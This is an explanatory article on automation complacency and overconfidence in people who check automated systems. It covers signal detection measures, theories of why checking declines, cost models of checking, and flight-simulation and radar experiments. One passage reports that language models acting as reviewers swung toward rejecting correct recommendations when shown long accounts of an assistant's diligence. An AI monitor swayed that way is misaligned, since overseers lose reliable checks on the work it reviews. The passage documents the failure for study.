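# Complacency and overconfidence in people who review automated systems

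## What it means for a rested, competent reviewer to stop noticing errors

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, so that errors get through. The term comes from aviation, where it described pilots and air-traffic controllers who assumed that all was well and stopped checking. It can also apply to a radiologist who reviews a scan-reading program's findings or a programmer who approves generated code. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring what the system does and intervening when something is wrong, and they warn that it can fail easily.

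One of their examples is a tool that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. Suppose an experienced radiologist, well rested and under no time pressure, reviews the tool's reports. The tool has been right on the last four hundred scans. On the next one, it reports no bleeding but has missed a thin bleed along the inside of the skull, of a kind she has taught students to find. She scrolls through the images faster than she did in her first week with the tool, doesn't notice the bleed and approves the report.

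The radiologist is a reviewer, someone whose job is to check an automated system's output or actions and correct or stop wrong ones. The bleed is a silent defect, an error that produces no warning and passes the routine checks. She already had the time and the training, and more sleep would not have helped her find it.

### What counts as complacency

Definitions of complacency vary, but in a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey identified three features that most of them share: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less than some standard requires, and performance suffers in a way that others can observe, through a missed error or a late response. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues restate these features in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019).

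It is hard to set a standard for how much checking is enough. Inferring poor monitoring from a missed error alone is circular, an objection that Merritt and colleagues take from earlier critics. By that inference, a radiologist who missed a faint bleed would be complacent even if she had studied every image. The alternative is to compare how much someone checks with the optimal amount, which requires some record of the checking, such as eye movements or the time spent on each scan.

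Someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails, because other work needs the attention more, may be dividing that attention sensibly. Missing an error is then bad luck, although the everyday meaning of "complacency" implies fault. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people doing several tasks at once. A well-known 1993 experiment found that the system's reliability affected monitoring only when participants had other tasks to do. The evidence is therefore less settled for the unhurried radiologist with only one task.

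### Other ways to miss the same bleed

The radiologist could also miss the bleed because of automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants. In that case, she studies the images carefully enough to notice a faint bright line, but dismisses it because the tool put the probability of a bleed at 2%. If she had written down her own reading before seeing the tool's, her notes would probably include the line. Procedures like this, which make reviewers think for themselves, are called cognitive forcing.

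Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgement or checking than its accuracy justifies. Here the radiologist gives the scan a quick look because she is certain she could never overlook a bleed of that size.

Fatigue is reduced capacity from long work or lost sleep, and rest restores it. At the end of a night shift, a tired reviewer looks straight at a bleed on a scan without registering it, and the next afternoon she finds it at once. Time pressure means having less time for an item than an adequate check needs, as when forty scans are waiting and she can give each one thirty seconds. Lack of skill is a separate cause, which rest or more time would not fix. A junior doctor with a free morning might look at the right image for long enough and still not know what a thin bleed looks like. Gaube and colleagues add a condition outside the reviewer, which is whether the information is available,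 since nobody can find the bleed if the display leaves out the image that shows it.

The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals the longer a person watches for them, is hard to place in this scheme. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, treat it as an example of cognitive fatigue, although it can appear in people who were rested when they started. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, note that its cause is still in question after more than 75 years of study. The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, requires neither a long watch nor a machine. It can also affect a radiologist who reads scans unaided when few of them show a bleed.

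Researchers also classify reviewers' errors by what the reviewer did. An error of omission is a failure to act on a problem, typically because the system raised no alarm, as when the radiologist approves the report that omits the bleed. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as she would if the tool marked a harmless calcium deposit as fresh blood and she ordered treatment because of it. Either type of error can have different causes. She might order the treatment because she never opened the images, which is complacency, or because she recognized the deposit as harmless but deferred to the tool, which is automation bias.

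### Seeing an error and calling it

Signal detection theory, which began with psychological studies of perception, separates sensitivity from the criterion, two factors that a count of missed errors doesn't distinguish. Wrong outputs look worse to a reviewer on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look harmless and some correct outputs look odd. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before calling an output wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs of AI.

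Two observed rates are enough to estimate both quantities. H is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and flags. F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z turns a share into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) about −1 and z(2.3%) about −2. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

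d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct output, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means that the reviewer leans neither way, a positive c that they lean towards approving, and a negative c that they lean towards flagging.

The table shows how the numbers differ for three invented reviewers. The last two columns are based on each reviewer checking 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

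| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −(1 − 1)/2 = 0 | 17 | 157 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 | −(0 − 2)/2 = 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Weak | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | −(0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0 | 14 | 304 |

The reluctant reviewer can tell good output from bad as well as the even-handed one, but she hesitates to flag errors and lets half of them through. The weak reviewer doesn't share her hesitation, though he is worse at telling good output from bad. He catches more errors than she does, but he also raises 304 false flags. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would prefer him. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) criticise vigilance research for relying on that rate alone, since a change in either sensitivity or criterion can alter it.

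Other common measures are just as misleading. The reluctant reviewer makes the right decision on 97% of outputs and the even-handed one on 84%, but someone who approved everything without reading it would be right on 98%. The override rate, the share of all outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, rises as readily with suspicion as with skill. It is about 3% for the reluctant reviewer, 17% for the even-handed one and 32% for the weak one.

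*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a stark case of reviewers who were suspicious but poor at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, though the reviewers were language models, not people. Five models judged recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and could always see the evidence of the error. As the experimenters attached longer accounts of how carefully an assistant had done the work, the models' overall catch rate stayed between 99% and 100%, but the most susceptible model's rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

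Whether a strict criterion is a fault depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless flag. The reluctant reviewer's cut-off is an impression about seven times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so an output exactly at her cut-off has odds of 7 to 49, or one chance in eight, of being wrong. She approves anything that looks better than that. Her cut-off is the best one if a missed error does seven times the harm of a needless flag. For a bleed in the head the ratio is surely far higher, so she is demanding too much evidence before she flags an output.

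Which remedy is likely to work also depends on this distinction. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual reason is a change of criterion. Remedies based on that explanation would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the wider research, reports a similar argument that motivation and effort make people more cautious about reporting a signal, and that this may account for much of what looks like failing perception.

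### When the reviewer was not looking

Both formulas assume that the reviewer attended to every output, but lapses of attention can mimic either pattern. If the even-handed reviewer's mind wanders on 44% of outputs and he flags half of those at random, his catch rate drops to 69% and his false flags rise to 31%. He then has the same figures as the weak reviewer, although his ability to spot errors has not changed. Suppose a sharper reviewer catches 83% of errors and wrongly flags 3.8% of correct outputs when she looks. If she approves two outputs in five without looking, her rates fall to 50% and 2.3%, the same as the reluctant reviewer's. Approving without looking is the plainest form of complacency, and it can produce the same rates as a strict criterion.

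Experiments on long watches suggest that such lapses are common enough to matter. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of stricter criteria, lower sensitivity and lapses. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary on that work, reanalysed data from 553 people on another task and attributed the decline in performance mainly to criterion changes and lapses, which leaves lower sensitivity as the most doubtful of the three mechanisms.

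Part of the doubt comes from a floor effect in the data. A reviewer who starts to need stronger evidence before flagging an output should make fewer false flags as well as fewer catches. But if she already flags almost no correct outputs, her false flags can't fall much, and the change in criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, describes how Thomson and colleagues tested this. Participants watched for words that named four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to decline when calculated over all responses, but when it was calculated over only targets and lures, it held steady and only the criterion changed.

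The same problem is worse with reviewers of a reliable system, because there are few errors to count and the ones they miss usually stay unknown. An organisation can get round this by planting known errors in the review queue to test or train the reviewer. Small samples are still a problem. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a standard correction that adds half a catch and one wrong output to the tally, giving 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, with the same adjustment to the false flags. They also caution that d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the reviewer's impressions of wrong and right outputs both follow normal curves of equal spread. An organisation can test that assumption if reviewers give graded ratings, but not if they only approve or reject.

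### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

The radiologist may believe that the tool is nearly always right, that she would have noticed any error, or both. When she disagrees with the tool, trust in it inclines her to defer to it, while confidence in herself inclines her to overrule it. When a report looks fine at a glance, both beliefs lead her to approve it quickly.

Trust in the tool is also different from complacency. Merritt and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can draw operators' attention away from a system they do not trust. They asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems in imagined situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers moderately well (the absolute correlation was 0.42). They also added predictive power beyond the other traits measured, including a general readiness to trust machines. Because participants described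 imagined behaviour, the result is stronger evidence that the two attitudes differ than that they predict who will miss errors at work.

A reviewer's confidence in herself can concern a single decision or her checking as a whole. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and a reviewer can be well calibrated about one but not the other. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reluctant reviewer approves 967, and 957 of those approvals are correct. If she feels 99% sure of each approval, her calibration on single approvals is close to perfect. If she also believes that she catches nine errors in ten, she is badly overconfident about her checking, because she catches only five in ten. She can't tell the ten errors she approved from correct outputs unless someone points them out.

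## Theories of why checking declines

Researchers disagree about why a radiologist might scroll faster by her four-hundredth clean report than she did in her first week with an automated tool. Some attribute the change to the job, others to her attention, her view of the tool or her view of herself, and a few doubt that she is doing anything wrong.

### A job that people do badly

The oldest of these arguments, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns the job itself. Bainbridge wrote about operators in process industries who had once run the plant by hand and now watched a computer run it. Engineers had installed the computer because it could do the work better than the operators, then asked the operators to check that it was working well.

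Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators would fail to monitor automated systems reliably. Very little happens on the displays of a plant that is running normally, and she concluded from early experiments on watchkeeping that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively to such a display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it. Someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, but operators don't watch equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

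Bainbridge's last reason applies even to an operator whose attention never slips. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge called the operator's monitoring task impossible, because the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the computer.

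If Bainbridge was right, hiring more conscientious operators would achieve little. Her half-hour limit fits the radiologist badly, though, because every scan brings something new to look at and a decision to make. The radiologist can also compare the tool's answer with the images, so Bainbridge's point about impossible checks applies more strongly to a bank clerk who approves a credit score that a program has built from hundreds of variables. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) also draw from Bainbridge the point that people who monitor a job need the skills of that job to know what to look for.

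### Attention that goes elsewhere

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They treated the two as overlapping results of how the person, the situation and the automated system interact.

One explanation is that an operator with several tasks learns to look less at the automated one, because it rarely needs her and the others often do. This helps her other tasks and does no harm while the system works, but she is looking elsewhere when it fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites eye-movement studies that fit this account, in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation on than under manual control.

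This theory predicts that checking will decline mainly when other work competes for the reviewer's attention, as it did in the 1993 experiment. Checking should decline less if the system's reliability keeps changing, because the reviewer can't settle into checking rarely. After a visible failure, the reviewer should pay more attention again.

Checking can decline even when the reviewer isn't smug. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist computer simulation, in which networks of simple units learn from experience. These networks have no attitude toward the machine, yet the simulation accounts for the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of changing reliability and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator.

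Even without a second task, the radiologist could start thinking about something other than the scan. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that this happens to people who supervise very reliable systems. In the studies they review, people's minds wandered from what they were doing between 24% and 60% of the time. Mind wandering is more common when a task is monotonous, easy or familiar, and a tool that is nearly always right makes checking all three. In one flight simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system.

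On this theory, the reviewer senses that the system doesn't need her full effort, so she puts in less, and her mind wanders to dinner or a family quarrel. She then takes in less of the scan and understands the case less well. This makes it harder for her to stay interested in the case, so her attention declines further.

Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency frees attention that then wanders, or mind wandering comes first and makes it easier to become complacent. If mind wandering comes first, reviewers' minds should also wander when they use a dull tool that is often wrong.

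Both accounts assume that spare attention goes somewhere, but Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that it disappears. According to their theory of malleable attentional resources, a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a lighter workload, so she has less of it available when an error appears. Giving an unhurried reviewer more time per scan could then make her worse at catching errors. To test the theory without circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on the missed errors.

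### First impressions and unpunished shortcuts

Ellen Langer, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that people who first meet something without a reason to think hard about it tend to accept one view of it and keep that view. She called this premature cognitive commitment. In an experiment she published with Benzion Chanowitz in 1981, people read about an invented perceptual disorder, and the experimenters later told them that they had it. Those who had seen no reason to think about the disorder as they read did worse on later tests than those who had considered in advance how they would cope.

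A reviewer might form such a commitment in her first week. The tool comes with an impressive accuracy figure and gets the early, routine cases right, so she concludes that it works. Each later success in the same setting strengthens that view. When the hospital buys a new scanner, which the tool may handle less well, she doesn't reconsider whether the tool still works.

If Langer's explanation is correct, the timing of a tool's errors should affect how closely people check it. Suppose two tools each make two errors in their first 200 outputs, but one makes both in the first 20 and the other makes both in the last 20. A reviewer who only counted errors would estimate a 1% error rate for both tools. People who form early commitments would keep checking the first tool more closely, because they saw it fail when they began using it.

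The theory of learned carelessness, proposed by the German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, suggests the reverse. In their theory, how carefully people check depends on what happened when someone recently took a shortcut, so the second tool, with its recent errors, should get the closer check. The habit begins when a reviewer skips one step, such as looking at the scan from a second angle. She saves a minute and nothing bad happens, so she skips it again. After a while she no longer does that step routinely and is ready to skip another.

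Rare errors make this shortcut easy to learn. Suppose the tool is wrong on 0.5% of scans, and skipping the step lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 40%. The shortcut lets through one more error in every 500 scans. It does no harm on the other 499, and she may never hear about the error she missed. A reviewer who learned of each miss the next morning should stay careful even with an excellent tool.

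People also become careless when there is no automated system to trust. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track team had walked back from their work without incident while trains were still running, so after lunch they assumed they could safely do it again. Learned carelessness explains this well, but it is less useful for explaining why people would check a machine less than they check a colleague.

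### Confidence in one's own checking

A reviewer may distrust the tool and still check too little because she thinks a glance is enough. Her experience seems to confirm this, because she knows only about the errors she caught. If she has caught eight errors, her record looks perfect to her whether she missed none or twenty, so she concludes that she can check faster.

Sieck and Arkes found in three experiments that overconfidence is hard to reduce. Participants used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They seldom consulted it, were less accurate than it and were highly overconfident. Neither telling them the outcomes nor giving them ordinary feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. An enhanced form of calibration feedback did, and it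 also made them rely more on the equation.

These participants were too sure of themselves to use an aid that would have helped them. Overconfident reviewers could likewise overrule a tool when it is right, or they could accept its errors because they think they would have noticed any. The experiments are therefore better evidence that overconfidence persists than that it shortens checks.

Experience could make the problem worse. Earl Wiener, who studied human error in aviation, wrote in 1981 that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 finding that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. This is evidence against lack of skill as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether self-confidence or trust in the machine is responsible, since a long career gives a pilot more of both.

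### When checking less is correct

All these theories assume that the reviewer should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned this in 2000. They wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted by Aerossurance), although the fault may lie in poor design. They judged monitoring against the best possible schedule of checks, which will still miss some errors because nobody can look everywhere at once. In a 2003 paper, Moray called monitoring complacent if it falls short of the best schedule, sceptical if it exceeds it and "eutactic" if it matches it.

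A small model shows what such a standard involves. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss if a wrong output gets through, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the reviewer pays c but still lets through the errors that the check misses, which makes c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is cheaper when

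p × q × L > c

A reviewer who stops checking will let errors through, but he is not complacent if checking costs more than it saves. Suppose a clerk reviews invoices that a program has read. A check costs $5 of his time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $500. If the program gets 2% of invoices wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so he should check them all. If it gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves an average of only $2, so he should not. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%.

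Reliance on a machine can also improve results overall. *Automation* reports an experiment in which people with a decision aid made errors of omission that people without one did not. But on events where the aid made no error, the people who had it were right more often (89% against 84%).

Checking can be worthwhile even when errors are rare, if each error does enough harm. If a missed bleed does $1 million of harm and a careful look at the scan costs $50, checking pays as long as the tool is wrong more than once in 16,000 scans. Few hospitals could show that a tool is wrong less often than that. Moray's argument is therefore a fair defence of the clerk but a weak defence of the radiologist.

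The clerk also has to estimate p, and a clean record is weaker evidence than he might think. A program with a true error rate of 1.5% would still read 200 invoices in a row correctly about 5% of the time (0.985^200). After such a run, statisticians conventionally treat error rates up to 1.5% as still possible. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of clean outputs. At 1.5%, a check is worth 0.015 × 0.8 × $500 = $6, which is more than it costs. The clerk would need 240 clean invoices to bring the limit down to the break-even point. The radiologist's 400 clean scans rule out only error rates above 0.75%.

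The clerk may still be right to stop checking, because 1.5% is the pessimistic end of the range. If he initially thought every error rate equally likely, his best estimate after 200 clean invoices is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. A check is then worth $2, and he should stop. Two hundred clean outputs can therefore justify either choice, depending on what he believed beforehand and how cautious the job requires him to be.

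The formula also leaves out what he learns about the program by checking. This learning makes checks more valuable early on and after every update. Gaube and colleagues note that an AI system's performance can degrade over time, so even a long record may be out of date.

A more serious problem is that a "clean" record usually means only that the reviewer found no errors. If a clerk who catches 80% of errors has found none in 200 invoices, the upper limit on the rate of errors he would catch is 1.5%, so the true error rate could be nearly 1.9%. A check could then be worth $7.50, and he would need to find no errors in 300 invoices to reach the break-even point.

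The less a clerk checks a program's work, the more misleading his record of its errors becomes. Suppose the program gets 2% of invoices wrong, so that 200 invoices contain four errors on average. If the clerk checks properly and catches four errors in five, he has a 4% chance of finding none. If he skims and catches one in five, the chance is 45%. If he doesn't look at all, he will never find any. A clerk can therefore start with a reasonable decision to check a little less, take the cleaner record as evidence that he was right, and end up checking far too little.

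The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile also depends on whose loss L is. Suppose a missed error costs the firm $500 but causes the clerk only the equivalent of $100 in trouble with his manager. For the clerk, checking is then worthwhile only when more than 6.25% of invoices are wrong. He is complacent by the firm's standard, but the firm has given him too little reason to check carefully, which is close to what Moray and Inagaki meant by poor design.

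*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the idea of a best schedule to data from an earlier flight simulation experiment by calculating how often participants should have looked at each task. For that simulation, the best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did not justify looking less often. Participants whose automation was consistently and highly reliable did monitor less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient as the experiment went on, which looks more like learning the task than complacency, since complacency should have made their monitoring worse.

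### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, a popular idea mistaken for a scientific explanation. Their first criticism was that such models substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, writers have equated complacency with overconfidence, self-satisfaction and several other things. Saying that a pilot missed a warning through complacency, and that complacency is a kind of self-satisfaction, does not explain why the pilot missed it.

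Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that folk models can't be proved wrong. If every missed error shows complacency and every caught error shows its absence, no observation can count against the idea. Finally, they argued that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. Aerossurance gives a possible example. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 and classed 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity", which Aerossurance suggests may have been a convenient label. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on observable behavior.

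In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on around one), mental workload and trust in automation against criticism from Dekker, Hollnagel and a colleague. They cited many experiments on each concept and argued that the critics were wrong to call the concepts unfalsifiable. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. Because all three are also distinct from performance, an experimenter can measure an operator's trust without waiting for a mistake.

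Complacency was not among the three, and it is harder to defend in this way because its usual definition includes a visible loss of performance, so it can't be wholly distinct from performance. It remains open to the folk-model charge when it is used to explain a single miss with no record of how the person had been checking.

The objection that complacency cannot be falsified is weaker when researchers set a standard for correct checking and record what people do. The data can then contradict a claim of complacency, as they partly did in the sampling model. The objection that the term is applied too broadly still holds for much everyday and official use.

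Later work also supports the critics' preference for observable behaviour. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, found that people's trust in a system does not reliably predict how they use it. Some people report high trust but choose to work by hand, while others report low trust but use a poor system when they are busy. Drnec and colleagues prefer two terms that describe only behaviour. Reliance means taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and compliance means doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. They consider complacency and automation bias hard to measure objectively.

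The critics have since broadened their argument. *Ergonomics and sustainability* (2013) attributes the field's devotion to systematic evidence partly to a desire for scientific respectability. Hollnagel and Dekker argued in 2024 that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts, when in fact people fill the gaps between a design and real conditions by varying how they work. This is a good reason not to punish every departure from a checklist, but it doesn't help a hospital decide how closely someone should look at a scan.

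### How to tell the causes apart

To explain why checking declines, rather than just name the decline, complacency has to predict something that the other explanations do not. Four changes in working conditions help distinguish between the explanations.

A break should restore a tired reviewer's performance, but even two weeks away won't change a complacent reviewer's opinion of the tool. The effect on mind wandering is less clear. Mind wandering increases with time on a task, so a short break might restore some attention without changing the reviewer's opinion of the tool.

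A slower queue should immediately help a reviewer who was short of time. A complacent or overconfident reviewer will probably just finish early. A lighter load may help her a little if other tasks were distracting her, but under Young and Stanton's theory, a reviewer with too little to do could perform worse.

Seeing the tool fail should make a complacent reviewer check more, although perhaps only for that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that people whose alarm system had missed faults in training later relied less on its silence, but accepted its diagnoses as readily as before. Drnec and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which missed alarms make people rely less on the system's silence and false alarms make them less likely to act on its alarms.

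How a failure affects an overconfident reviewer depends on who catches it. If she catches it herself, she may take it as proof that her quick glance works. If a colleague shows her an error she approved, her confidence should fall, though the jurors experiment suggests it may not fall far.

A long error-free run should reduce checking through both complacency and overconfidence. Fatigue can cause the same decline if the run lasts a whole shift, so an experimenter should spread the run over two mornings and see whether the decline persists after a night's sleep. The prevalence effect can also cause it, because people miss any target more often when it is rare. To separate this effect from trust in automation, the experimenter could tell half the reviewers that a colleague produced the outputs and the other half that a machine did. If both groups miss equally many errors, trust in automation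 is not the reason for the decline.

The table gives the prediction for each cause acting alone. In practice a reviewer may be tired, rushed and complacent on the same afternoon.

| Cause | A break | A slower queue | A visible failure of the system | A long error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Little change | Little change, unless other tasks were competing for attention | Checking rises, perhaps only for that kind of failure | Checking falls |
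| Overconfidence | No change | Little change, as the reviewer finishes early | Confidence may rise if she caught the error, and fall if someone else did | Confidence rises and checks get shorter |
| Fatigue | Catch rate recovers | Some help if it allows rest between items | Brief alertness at most | No effect from the run itself, as the decline follows hours worked or sleep lost |
| Time pressure | No change if the same queue is waiting | Catch rate recovers at once | More checking of some items, at the expense of others | No change |
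| Lack of skill | No change | Little change | Little change, unless someone explains the error | No change |

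## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation

Several of these theories rely on the first experiment to give empirical evidence that complacency makes people worse at detecting an automated system's failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand, kept the fuel tanks at the right level, and watched the engine gauges for faults. An automated routine caught most of the faults, and participants had to catch the rest.

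*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a later version of the gauge task. The pointer on one of four gauges went off centre 16 times in every ten minutes. When the routine caught the fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When it didn't, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. Participants could notice a missed fault only by looking at the gauge itself.

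### Steady and changing reliability

In the 1993 experiment, the automated routine caught a constant share of faults for some participants. Prinzel gives that share as 87.5% for one group and 56.25% for another, though the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the lower figure as 52%. For the other participants, the routine switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes.

People monitoring an automated system whose reliability stayed constant caught 33% of the faults it missed, while people monitoring one whose reliability varied caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

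When an automated routine's reliability stayed constant, people monitored it about as poorly when it missed seven of every 16 faults as when it missed two, with no significant difference between the two. A routine that missed seven hardly deserved trust, so the result is hard to reconcile with theories that people relax because a machine has proved reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than reliability, which fits Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view early and then stop revising it.

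By a rough calculation, a steady routine that catches 87.5% of faults and a person who catches a third of the rest together catch about 92%. The changing routine catches only 72% on average, but a person who catches 82% of the rest brings the total to about 95%. If the steady routine caught 56.25% of faults, a person who caught a third of the rest would bring the total to about 71%. These figures do not justify installing erratic machines.

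Later experiments repeated the main result. Prinzel describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from a corner of the screen to the centre, in case their position was causing people to miss faults. People still monitored the steady routine poorly. Bagheri and Jamieson also replicated the effect in 2004. All of these experiments used similar versions of the same flight simulation, so they are stronger evidence that the effect is real than that it extends to other tasks.

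### Complacency or workload

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had only the gauges to watch. These participants caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied.

Overload alone can't explain the misses in the three-task version. Everyone had the same three tasks, and people with the changing routine caught 82% of the failures, so there was enough time to check adequately. They might have neglected the other tasks to do so, but in a similar comparison by Prinzel, people with the changing routine controlled their fuel no worse than people with the steady one.

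People detected failures poorly only when the automation performed consistently and they had other tasks to do at the same time. A firm belief that the automation works can't explain the misses alone. Someone with a single task could form the same belief and still catch nearly everything, perhaps because there was nothing else to look at.

This means that complacency and workload can't be cleanly separated. Suppose a reviewer keeps missing errors, and her manager takes away her other duties to find out why. If her catch rate recovers, the manager will probably conclude that she had too much to do. But the participants with the steady routine would have recovered too, and they were complacent by the usual definition, because they checked less than the routine's error rate warranted. If the manager had made the tool less predictable instead, the reviewer's catch rate might also have recovered,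 and the cause would have looked like complacency.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 96 people supervised several automated displays at once. The displays were reliable 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. People caught fewer of the automation's failures when the workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the display that is wrong, whereas after a miss the person has to find the problem unprompted. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how well they dismiss false alarms will therefore overestimate how many of the defects missed by the automation they catch.

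### An experiment that found almost no complacency

Four years before the flight simulation, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) of the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for complacency and found little. For *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they sat 40 students at a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that flagged these pairs, but it missed two of the 24, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. Each time, the student had 90 seconds to notice.

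The table compares how students with and without the aid handled the two pairs that it missed.

| | Early pair: noticed by | Early pair: average time | Late pair: noticed by | Late pair: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 seconds | 15 of 20 | 26.0 seconds |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 seconds | 16 of 20 | 23.9 seconds |

Detection worsened late in the session by about the same amount in both groups. With only 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. The late results are compatible with the aid raising the miss rate by about 30 percentage points or lowering it by 20.

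The only sign of complacency is that students with the aid took twice as long to notice the early pair as students without the aid. By the late pair, the students with the aid had already seen it make one mistake, and the gap had nearly closed, though partly because the students without the aid had slowed down.

Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues thought the session was too short for complacency to develop and the students had too little else to do. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the session lasted two hours, as long as the four flight sessions combined, and in those the effect appeared after 20 minutes. The lack of other work is more convincing, because it fits the finding that people who had only gauges to watch had near-perfect detection. Thackray and Touchstone also suggested motivation as an explanation. They had told the students with the aid that backing up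 the computer was an important part of the job, and both groups reported similar effort.

### One failure in a session

Even the better routine in the flight simulation missed two faults every ten minutes, which often reminded participants that it could fail. Molloy and Parasuraman removed these reminders in 1996 by having the automation fail only once. About half of the participants doing several tasks missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than early.

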